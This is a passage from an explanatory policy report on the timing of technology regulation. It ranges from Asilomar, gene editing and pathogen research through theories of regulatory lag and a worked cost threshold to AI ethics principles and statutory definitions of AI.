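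Critics of Asilomar object first to its agenda. The organisers left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, and limited discussion to laboratory accidents, on which microbiologists had the most to say. Most of the people who decided that the work could safely resume wanted to resume it, and the public was almost entirely absent. Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private.

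It is also hard to say what the rules prevented. If the feared bacteria were never very dangerous, there would probably have been no harm without the guidelines either. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to stop, write specific rules and loosen them later, but much weaker evidence that such rules avert disasters. The burden was modest, mainly delay and some expensive laboratories. But if the hazards had been real, NIH would have had no power over the companies that soon began making products with the technique.

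The gap for laboratories that take no NIH money is still open. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposes to replace the guidelines with a policy on all biological hazards to human health. The policy would cover privately funded work at any institution that takes NIH money. NIH asks the public how it might encourage other laboratories to comply voluntarily.

### He Jiankui's edited babies

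By 2015 a tool called CRISPR had made it cheap to change a chosen gene in a living cell. That April a Chinese team reported editing human embryos that could not develop into babies. Scientists again called a meeting, and in December the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. The organisers said in their closing statement that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour.

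Berg's committee had listed experiments, so any biologist could tell whether a colleague was doing one. The summit called for a broad consensus in society, but nobody could say when that had been reached, and the summit gave no one the job of deciding. In 2017 a report by the American national academies added that trials might be acceptable under strict conditions. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, later cited the report to defend his own.

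In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The father had HIV, but clinics already had a standard way to prevent him from infecting his children, so the girls gained little from the experiment. The edits didn't match the natural variant that protects some people from HIV, and nobody knew what effects the edits would have. A third edited child was born in 2019.

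China's health ministry had already barred clinics in 2003 from altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, but the rule carried no serious penalty. He Jiankui's team forged the ethics approval, and official investigators found that he had raised the money himself and avoided supervision. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. It convicted him of practising medicine without a licence, because Chinese criminal law had no offence of implanting an edited embryo. Two colleagues received shorter sentences.

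The legislature then created one. Since March 2021, anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can face up to seven years in prison. A new civil code, in force since January 2021, also requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. The criminal rule took effect 27 months after He's announcement, which was quick for a statute, but the three children had already been born.

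### Stop and start on dangerous pathogens

The US government controls funding for research that makes germs more dangerous, but it has repeatedly changed its policy on that research. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new properties, often to learn what a future epidemic might look like. In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

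In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The health department replaced the halt with case-by-case review in December 2017. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to suspend dangerous work until they revised or replaced the policy. He gave them 120 days to do so, but they took more than 14 months.

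The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for research that could cause serious harm to society and has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade immunity, and recreating an extinct one. If an experiment might meet the definition, a new independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. A scientist who unintentionally does banned work must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

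The drafters dropped fixed lists of pathogens and defined the danger by its outcome. The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines danger by outcome, through its general-purpose criterion, but it kept its lists as well. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of gain-of-function research, approves of the change, and argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that no number of lists could cover everything biologists might try. But without a list to check, a biologist has to judge whether experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of a harmful result.

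Even some supporters of tighter rules think the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research is too vague. In 虎嗅网's Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, fears that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. Agencies had suspended 40 projects since 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were studies of antibodies. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that blocking carefully regulated work could leave the United States less ready for the next outbreak.

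Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to tell institutions how to apply the policy, although an earlier passage of the same document allows 180. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still listed the NIH guidance as pending in late November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until the agency issues that guidance. More than 12 years after the first funding halt, the ban therefore works mainly through a suspension that officials meant to be temporary.

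The U.S. Government policy does not cover privately funded research. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require a new statute. Separate federal regulations bind private laboratories, but only for listed germs and toxins. The policy also does not cover purely computational work, even when software is used to design a new biological agent, unless a foreign country or entity of concern takes part. The White House has promised to create a group to monitor how AI and biology develop together.

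### A warning ten years ahead

The call for limits made furthest ahead of the technology concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed building blocks for proteins and right-handed ones for DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by shape, so they might miss it, and so might the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check.

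In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, and published a 299-page technical report with the evidence. Some of them had wanted to build a mirror cell, including the synthetic biologists Adamala and Glass, who say in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they started work on one around 2018. Adamala and Glass now want the research to stop unless compelling evidence shows that the risk is acceptable.

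The group estimated that the capability was at least a decade away. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* argues that this gives governments time to build safeguards as the science develops, while leaving researchers free to make individual mirror molecules, which could become longer-lasting drugs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took roughly ten years, so a decade might be enough to reach an international agreement.

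The danger from mirror organisms is still only a prediction. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language summary of the debate from kz24.news, notes that nobody has ever observed a complete mirror organism, and that British government advisers think its reversed chemistry might also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. Biologists disagree about whether to ban the work now.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not support attempts to make mirror organisms, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*. The American policy of July 2026 classifies making them as dangerous gain-of-function research, which barred federal funding for it 19 months after the warning. But no government had passed a law against making mirror organisms by September, 虎嗅网 reports. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could also cover privately funded laboratories, but the NIH rule on screening applies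 only to grant recipients' choice of suppliers and does not take effect until July 2027.

### Why the pause held in 1974

The gene splicers of 1974 were few and mostly knew one another, so a biologist who ignored the letter would have had to explain it to colleagues. NIH's control of funding mattered most after the pause ended, when scientists were competing again and had reasons to cut corners. By 2018 thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, and a single researcher broke the consensus without needing a grant from anyone who objected.

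Commercial pressure was also low in 1974, because there were no products to delay. Four years later, several firms were trying to make insulin, and scientists could point to a promising industry when they lobbied Congress. The evidence on safety had also become more reassuring, so money alone doesn't explain why the bills to regulate gene splicing failed. Mirror bacteria today are closer to where gene splicing was in 1974. Few people can work towards making them, no company sells anything that needs them, and some of the scientists best placed to build one have already given up that goal.

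Frontier AI developers are few, as the gene splicers were, but they raise their own money and already sell what they make. Each would lose revenue and perhaps its lead over the others if they paused. A government can't discipline them by withholding research grants, so it would need the kind of statute that Congress never passed for gene splicing.

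## How the timing problem was stated, 1960 to 2015

Decades before general-purpose AI existed, mathematicians, philosophers and lawyers were arguing about whether to pass a law before any harm had occurred. Some thought waiting would make control impossible, while others thought early rules would do more damage than the technology.

### Machines faster than their makers

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener used a checkers program to answer people who believed that a machine must always remain under its maker's control. By 1959, the program could beat the man who wrote it once it had practiced for 10 to 20 hours. It adjusted the weight it gave to features of the board based on past games, so its author could no longer foresee its tactics.

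Wiener reasoned that people control a machine by watching what it does and correcting it. This works only if they understand what is happening soon enough to act. A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even with perfect brakes. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who can't stand because he can't sense where his limbs are. The operator may have an off switch but not know when to press it. The owner of an automated bottle factory, for example, might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

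Wiener wanted people's understanding of their machines to improve as fast as the machines did. Where a machine would act too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to intervene, he wanted people to be sure beforehand that they had given it the right purpose. He did not propose a law, but his argument for deciding in advance applies even more to legislators than to operators, because legislators are slower.

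Sometimes one machine can stop another. On 6 May 2010, fifty years after Wiener's article appeared, automated selling helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. Computers at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The pause was automatic, but people had to install it beforehand. Exchanges also cancelled many of the worst trades, but some harms, such as deaths, can't be reversed. Wiener's argument would be weak if people regularly caught fast machines' errors before they did serious damage, or if the damage were usually this easy to undo.

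### Duties that grow with power

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a moral case for acting first. He set out its core in a lecture, *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972), and developed it most fully in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that older ethics dealt with people who lived near one another at the same time. Nobody needed science to know that they should keep a promise, and nobody was blamed for the distant effects of a well-meant act. But modern technology can affect the whole planet, and its effects accumulate and may be irreversible.

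Jonas concluded that people have a duty to find out what their technology will do, but can never fully meet it because they learn to do new things faster than they learn to predict the results. He therefore called ignorance "itself a reason for responsible restraint". He addressed this to governments more than to individuals, and asked them not to endanger "the permanence of genuine human life". He doubted that elected governments would listen, because people who have not been born can't vote or lobby.

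The book adds a method, which Jonas called a "heuristics of fear". Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* explains that he wanted people to forecast an invention's practical consequences vividly and let themselves be frightened by what might happen to later generations. Under this method, a gloomy forecast should count for more than a conflicting hopeful one when humanity's survival is at stake, and the purpose of predicting disaster is to help prevent it.

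This makes Jonas hard to refute, since his followers can count any disaster that never comes as a success. His examples from 1972 allow a partial test. He worried about technology that would control behaviour, extend life indefinitely or redesign future people, and he thought behaviour control was much closer to practical use than very long lives. Doctors now prescribe attention drugs to millions of schoolchildren, which comes close to one of his fears, and He Jiankui edited human embryos in 2018. But firms do not use brain stimulation to make employees work harder, and people still die of old age. A legislator reading this list in 1972 would have had trouble telling which items needed a law. Jonas gives a strong reason to take threats to human survival seriously, but little help in deciding what to forbid or when.

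### Collingridge's dilemma and the remedy

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, set out the dilemma named after him in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To prevent a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on they lack that knowledge, and by the time they have it, control has become "costly and slow".

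Collingridge's main example was the car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed the design of cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but changing cars means changing the many other things that depend on them, a problem Collingridge called entrenchment.

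Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that scholars of responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work, including much of his advice on what to do. Collingridge thought that better forecasting was hopeless and tried to make late control cheaper instead. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover and correct a mistake quickly and cheaply.

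Collingridge recommended keeping several technologies available so that society doesn't rely on one. When nobody knew what a mistake would cost to correct, he preferred the option with the lowest fixed costs, because less money would be lost if it failed. He also wanted people to keep monitoring a technology after it was established, and to give a real say to people whom experts and large firms usually leave out. He distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. The data centres behind frontier AI have most of these features. The models vary more, because a developer can withdraw one that runs only on its own servers but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

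He also noticed that forecasts can entrench a technology. Electricity planners who expect demand to grow build large power stations just in case. Customers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast comes true, and the planners conclude that they were right to build.

The same advice can apply to laws, which legislators also have to write without knowing the consequences. NIH, for example, loosened its gene-splicing guidelines within three years of issuing them. A law with an expiry date, or with a compute threshold that an agency can revise, is similarly easy to correct.

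Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring for a kind of pollution they didn't foresee. Collingridge rejects prediction, so he can't show that his remedy is worth its cost. But Croy also thinks people are rarely in total ignorance, and developers should keep at least some correctable options among those they pursue.

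Regulators have a better record than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety rules in the United States and other industrial democracies. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. For example, a new engine's exhaust still follows known chemistry. They also did well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where they couldn't calculate the risks precisely but competent organisations ran the systems and could build in several layers of protection.

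Regulators struggled when a technology caused harm in a new way. In the 1970s, for example, scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons, which were already in wide use, could destroy the ozone layer. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, whether the way of causing harm is new predicts trouble and delay better than whether the technology is new. On this reasoning, rules against AI-assisted break-ins to power grids should be easier to write than rules against loss of control over AI, because security engineers already know how break-ins work.

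The same article puts AI among technologies so loosely defined that a rule could easily cover the wrong activities. The successes it lists also include many cases in which regulators caught up late, for example after millions of dirty cars were already on the road. Catching up works if the damage builds slowly and the environment can recover. Collingridge's argument would be weaker if regulators often fixed entrenched technologies cheaply, and so would his remedy if technologies that are easy to correct caused as much lasting harm as those that are not.

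### Policy vacuums and slow law

In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the philosopher James Moor explained why computers in particular keep creating this problem. A computer can do any task that someone can express as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them, so nobody can list its uses in advance. Moor argued that these new abilities give people new choices, often without an adequate policy to guide them, and he called this gap a policy vacuum. People may also lack the concepts they need to fill it. For example, before legislators could decide how to protect a computer program, they had to decide whether it was more like a book, which copyright protects, or a process, which a patent might protect.

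Congress explicitly brought programs under copyright in 1980, but in 2014 the Supreme Court was still deciding which software inventions could be patented. The software industry grew enormously in the meantime, so a gap in the law can last for decades without disaster. Moor explains why such gaps keep opening, but not which ones are urgent. His argument would also be weaker if courts could usually settle new cases under existing law, as some lawyers believe.

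Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, set out the pacing problem in 2011. He argued that technology was speeding up while law was, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures have little time, and opponents can block a bill at many stages. Legislators may not return to a subject for years after passing a law on it. American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, invite comments, respond to them and then defend the final version in court. Lawyers call the resulting slowness ossification. Courts must wait for somebody to bring a case, and then decide only that case. As a result, some technologies fall under outdated rules and others under none.

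Marchant saw two solutions, slowing the technology or speeding up the law. He favoured speeding up the law, through tools such as soft law and rules that expire unless legislators renew them.

Asbestos regulation shows how slowly an agency can act. The US Environmental Protection Agency began work on a ban in 1979 and issued it in 1989. A federal appeals court threw out most of it in 1991 because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. The agency did not ban the last type of asbestos still imported until 2024. The delay came from procedure and industry opposition rather than from new technology, since people have used asbestos for thousands of years. In contrast, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If a rule's delay depends mostly on who opposes it, faster technology isn't the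 main cause of lag, although it makes any delay more harmful.

### Four problems called lag

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, thinks complaints about law lagging behind technology mix up several problems, and she distinguished four in work published from 2007.

| Problem | Example | What may fix it |
|---|---|---|
| New conduct needs its own rule | Implanting edited human embryos | A new statute |
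| Nobody is sure how the existing law applies | Whether an email counts as a written contract | A court ruling or official guidance |
| An existing rule covers too much or too little | Ownership of land up to the sky, which would have made every flight a trespass | A court ruling or an amendment |
| An existing rule has lost its purpose | Britain's rule, until 1896, that someone must walk ahead of a motor vehicle | Repeal |

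Of these, only new conduct clearly calls for a new law. General legal doctrines can handle much of the rest, because judges can apply an old principle to a new machine. In 1916, for example, New York's highest court heard the case of a driver who was hurt when a wheel on his Buick collapsed. Earlier cases, some about stagecoaches, mostly let an injured person sue only whoever had sold them the vehicle, in this case a dealer. The court held that a manufacturer must take care whenever a badly made product would endanger people, and so extended negligence law to cars without a new statute.

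Bennett Moses sees limits to broad wording, because drafters who try to make a law "technology neutral" can still only imagine the technologies they know. She therefore also wants courts, agencies and law reform bodies to keep adjusting the law. Her approach, like liability in general, is better suited to harms that happen often and leave someone able to sue than to a rare disaster. Several more cases like He Jiankui's, in which existing law could punish serious harm but did not deter it, would be strong evidence for writing specific rules earlier.

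### The case against early rules

The precautionary principle entered international policy mainly through environmental law. At Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions of the principle require the developer to prove that a new product is safe before anyone may use it.

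Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, attacked the stronger versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that they can't guide anyone, because doing nothing, regulating and banning may all cause harm. People who think precaution favors one option are usually noticing only one of the risks. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power as a precaution and burns coal instead may cause more deaths. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the eventual deaths from the Chernobyl accident at about 4,000, while pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

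Despite his objection to precaution, Sunstein accepted stronger measures against catastrophes, especially when nobody can estimate their probability, as long as the measures don't create comparable dangers. His objection would be weaker if early rules rarely had serious side effects.

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies and business models by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He thinks courts, social norms and narrower laws can deal with other problems as they appear. If governments make policy around the worst outcomes, he argues, they will also prevent the best ones. He points to the internet, which American officials left largely to private companies in the 1990s. American companies went on to lead the world, but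 they also had plenty of investors and a large home market, so light regulation may not be the only reason they succeeded.

Medicine offers a strong counterexample. West German pharmacies sold the sedative thalidomide from 1957, and roughly 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe defects after their mothers took it. In the United States, manufacturers already had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, under a law Congress passed in 1938 after another medicine poisoned more than 100 people. Frances Kelsey, a Food and Drug Administration official, kept asking for better evidence and never approved thalidomide, and the country had only about 17 known cases. An advance rule can therefore prevent a harm that its drafters never imagined, if it makes developers test their products. Such rules also keep useful drugs from patients while companies run the tests, the kind of drawback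 that worries Sunstein and Thierer.

### Keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that delaying an irreversible development, such as damming a valley, can have a value of its own when people will later learn more about the benefits and costs.

Suppose that building a dam now brings a net gain of 15 in the first period. In the second period, the dam is equally likely to be worth 40 more than the wild valley or 60 less. Building now is worth 15 + 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = 5 on average, which is better than never building. But if people wait one period to learn the dam's value, they can build only if it is worth more than the valley. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 40 = 20 on average, because they give up the early gain of 15 but avoid the chance of losing 60. Arrow and Fisher's result holds even if people don't mind taking risks, because the extra value comes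 from learning something while they can still act on it.

Both sides can use this argument. Someone who wants early rules can say that releasing a dangerous technology is hard to undo, like building the dam. Someone who wants to wait can say the same about passing a law that creates an agency and an industry of compliance lawyers. The case for waiting fails if nobody would learn anything by waiting, or if the disaster may happen before they do.

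### A worked threshold

Suppose a legislature can pass a rule now or wait for better evidence and pass one later. Let *p* be the chance that a serious loss occurs before the later rule would take effect, *L* the size of that loss, and *e* the share of the expected loss that the early rule would prevent. Passing the rule now would then prevent a loss of *e*·*p*·*L* on average.

Acting early also has costs. The rule costs *C* to follow, and waiting would have saved a share *s* of this. There is a chance *q* that the early rule is wrong, in which case being stuck with it costs *R*. The legislature should act early if

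*e*·*p*·*L* > *s*·*C* + *q*·*R*

With *e* = 0.5, *L* = 1,000, *C* = 10, *s* = 0.5, *q* = 0.5 and *R* = 40, the left-hand side is 500*p* and the right-hand side is 5 + 20 = 25, so acting early is worthwhile if *p* is above 5%.

| Change to the example | Acting early pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Easy to repeal (*R* = 4) | 1.4% |
| Hard to repeal (*R* = 200) | 21% |
| Ineffective (*e* = 0.1) | 25% |
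| Ineffective but easy to repeal (*e* = 0.1, *R* = 4) | 7% |
| Ten times the loss (*L* = 10,000) | 0.5% |

If *e* falls to 0.02, the threshold rises to 125%, so no danger of this size would justify the rule. *e* should count only what the new rule adds to existing law, including general doctrines. The first line of the table is rather generous. If the rule is wrong half the time and a wrong rule prevents nothing, *e* can reach 0.5 only if the right rule always works. If the right rule works half the time, *e* is 0.25 and the threshold doubles to 10%.

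The value of *p* depends on how long legislators expect the later rule to take. If the yearly chance of the loss is 2% and the later rule would bind in 18 months, *p* is about 3%, and in the original example waiting is better. If the later rule would take three years, *p* is nearly 6% and acting now is better. Slow lawmaking is therefore a reason to start sooner, although an early rule prevents nothing during its own phase-in, which lowers *e*.

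Collingridge would have objected that nobody knows *p* or *q* for a new technology, and a very large *L* can justify almost any rule, however unlikely the disaster. Legislators have some control over *R* and *e*. An expiry date lowers *R* by making a bad rule easier to escape, but it may also lower *e*, because companies that expect the rule to lapse may put off complying. If an expiry date cut *R* from 40 to 4 and halved *e* to 0.25, the threshold would be 2.8%, well below the original 5%.

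## Ethics principles without enforcement, 2016 to 2021

The first wave of written standards for AI was soft law. Companies, professional bodies and governments published dozens of statements of principle between 2016 and 2021. Such statements impose little burden and are easy to replace, so publishing one early is worthwhile if it improves developers' behaviour even slightly, or if legislators can build on it later.

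### Asilomar, the OECD and UNESCO

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, produced one of the earliest sets of AI ethics principles at its Asilomar conference in January 2017. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers compiled a list from existing reports, surveyed the attendees and revised the list. Small groups then reworked the wording at the conference, and the organisers kept only the principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

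The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles, which about 5,700 people have signed. They cover topics ranging from privacy to an arms race in autonomous weapons. Under the principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and AI systems that improve or copy themselves should be subject to "strict safety and control measures".

Loose wording made 90% agreement easier to reach. According to one principle, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because experts disagree about those limits. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy signed and concluded that everyone should prepare for AI to become as capable as possible. Dan Weld, another computer scientist, also signed, but he was bothered by the hint that superhuman AI might arrive soon, which he thought distracted from nearer problems such as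 job losses.

Governments then agreed on principles through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. A committee agreed in May 2018 to set up an expert group, more than 50 experts met four times, and ministers adopted the text in May 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles, under which AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights, be transparent, be secure and safe, and have someone accountable for it. The OECD also advised governments to invest in research and prepare workers for change. Forty-two countries signed up at first, and 46 had by July 2021, according to the law firm White & Case's *AI Watch*. OECD recommendations create a political expectation but aren't legally binding.

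UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, commissioned its own text in November 2019, and all 193 member states adopted it two years later. The United States, home to most frontier developers, had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and had no vote. The text covers much of the same ground as the OECD's but also rejects using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2021) notes that China voted for it. Inter Press Service (2021) pointed out that some member states were known to use AI for such surveillance. Adopting the text did not require them to stop, because it is voluntary and UNESCO only asks members to report on their progress.

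All three texts took less time than any of the weapons treaties, the quickest of which took three and a half years. But nobody could enforce them, so their rule delay never ended.

### Shared words, different meanings

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 sets of ethics guidelines for AI, most of them published after 2016. They searched four online collections and the Google results for six phrases such as "AI principles", then followed up references until April 2019. They labelled relevant passages and grouped the labels into eleven principles.

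No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

The documents agreed mostly on the names of the principles. Jobin and colleagues found that they differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. On transparency, some recommended that developers disclose source code, and others that they disclose how they used data or what their systems couldn't do. Data protection offices and nonprofits mainly proposed audits, while companies proposed most of the technical solutions. Few documents defined responsibility, and they differed on whether it lay with developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Some aims also conflicted. For example, collecting larger and more varied datasets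 to reduce bias makes it harder to give people control over their own data.

These counts are a rough guide, since a document that mentions privacy once counts as much as one devoted to it. Jobin and colleagues also included only documents in five European languages, and none on their list came from China. They cite only one document, from Britain's Royal College of Physicians, as treating technology that outpaces regulation as a harm in itself.

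### Does reading a code change decisions?

Software developers have had a code of ethics since 1972, when the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted one. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code's latest version on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

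Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. McNamara and colleagues told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code of ethics, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas, many based on questions developers had posted online, by choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

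The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced diesel cars' pollution only during emissions tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would have reliably detected only a gap of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points on a single dilemma. The comparison group was also told that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code added to that general appeal. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. Among earlier studies, mostly of business decisions, several found that a code reduced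 unethical choices and others found no effect.

Knowing about a real disaster may matter more. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would write the cheating software. Their answers differed significantly from those of the other students. McNamara and colleagues didn't assign this knowledge at random, so perhaps more conscientious students follow such news. If the effect is real, it weakens the hope that principles will restrain developers before the first serious harm.

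### Why principles work better in medicine

Many AI principles resemble the four that doctors use, which are to respect patients' choices, do good, avoid harm and treat people justly. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that the doctors' principles have influence because medicine meets four conditions that AI development doesn't.

| Condition | Medicine | AI development |
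|---|---|---|
| Common aim and duty of care | Doctors must put the patient's interests first | Companies' main duty is to shareholders |
| Professional history | Centuries of norms about what a good doctor does | Developers from many fields, with short and abstract codes |
| Ways to put principles into practice | Ethics committees, precedents, professional boards | Methods tried mainly in universities |
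| Accountability | Malpractice suits, loss of licence | Expulsion from a society that nobody has to join |

In an interview excerpted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the Asilomar conference, said its participants were setting standards for a field with "no cohesive identity".

Mittelstadt concludes that developers can interpret the principles as they like. Reasonable people understand words such as "fairness" and "dignity" differently, and each meaning may require a different design. A company loses nothing by signing, improves its reputation and gives policymakers a reason not to regulate. He also cites a review of many studies, which found that a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation built it into its culture and enforced it. That finding fits McNamara and colleagues'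 result, since nobody in their imaginary company enforced the code.

His comparison is partly between an old field and a young one. Medicine acquired many of its rules only after serious harm. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and an American research law of 1974 followed the Tuskegee study, in which officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. AI development might acquire similar institutions, but if they also come only after serious harm, they will be too late to protect the first victims.

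### From principles to statutes

Defenders reply that the principles prepared the ground for law. Mittelstadt himself would call the approach successful if it led to a legal framework with clear duties towards users. He thought stronger legal accountability unlikely in the near term, but the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act less than two years later.

Legislators certainly borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system. In 2019 the OECD defined it as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covered systems that generate text and images.

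| Text | Date | Whose objectives? | What the system influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | May 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | "real or virtual environments" |
| US National AI Initiative Act | January 2021 | "human-defined objectives" | "real or virtual environments" |
| OECD revision | November 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "physical or virtual environments" |
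| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "physical or virtual environments" |

The definitions match too closely for coincidence, and the later laws follow the OECD's revision. A shared definition saves drafting time and makes it easier for companies to comply with several laws at once. But it only settles what a law is about, and legislators could have written another one. The American act of 2021 mainly coordinates research and places no safety duties on developers. SB 53 does impose such duties, but it uses a compute threshold to decide which developers they apply to, and none of the three sets of principles contains such a threshold.

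The Asilomar principles had even less legal effect. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, and a later resolution lists all 23, but neither resolution required developers to do anything. California did not adopt binding safety duties for frontier developers until SB 53, more than eight and a half years after the Asilomar conference.

### What "AI should be safe" leaves out

The Asilomar safety principle states that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their operational lives, "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The OECD's version states that they should not pose "unreasonable" risks. A developer whose model had helped burglars could plausibly claim to have followed both.

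Drafters need to add several things before a third party can tell whether a developer has complied. The invented rule below covers only the risk that a model will break into computer networks.

| What to add | Invented wording | A likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The company that trained the model | Another firm may modify the model and make it more dangerous |
| Trigger | Before releasing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | A smaller model may be just as capable |
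| Measure | The model fails all of 100 attempts to break into a test network | Real networks differ from the test |
| Checker | A laboratory approved by a government agency | Few laboratories have the skills |
| Sanction | No release until the model passes, and a fine of up to 2% of revenue for breaking the rule | A rich company may accept the fine |

Measuring a model's abilities is the hardest part. Even if a model fails all 100 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of getting in at least once. To rule out a success rate above 0.1%, the laboratory would need about 3,000 failures in a row. It would also have to try seriously to draw out the model's abilities, since a weak attempt makes any model look safe.

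Drafters can use existing laws as a model for who must comply with a rule and how to penalize violations, but the measure of compliance depends on technical knowledge that may not exist yet. Legislators could therefore pass the rest of the rule early and let an agency set and revise the measure, though the rule would prevent little harm until the agency had set it.

### When values get in the way

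Some measures also force drafters to choose between values. Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants likely to reoffend. In group A, 50 of 100 defendants will reoffend, and in group B, 20 of 100. The software flags 80% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. By those two measures, it treats the groups equally.

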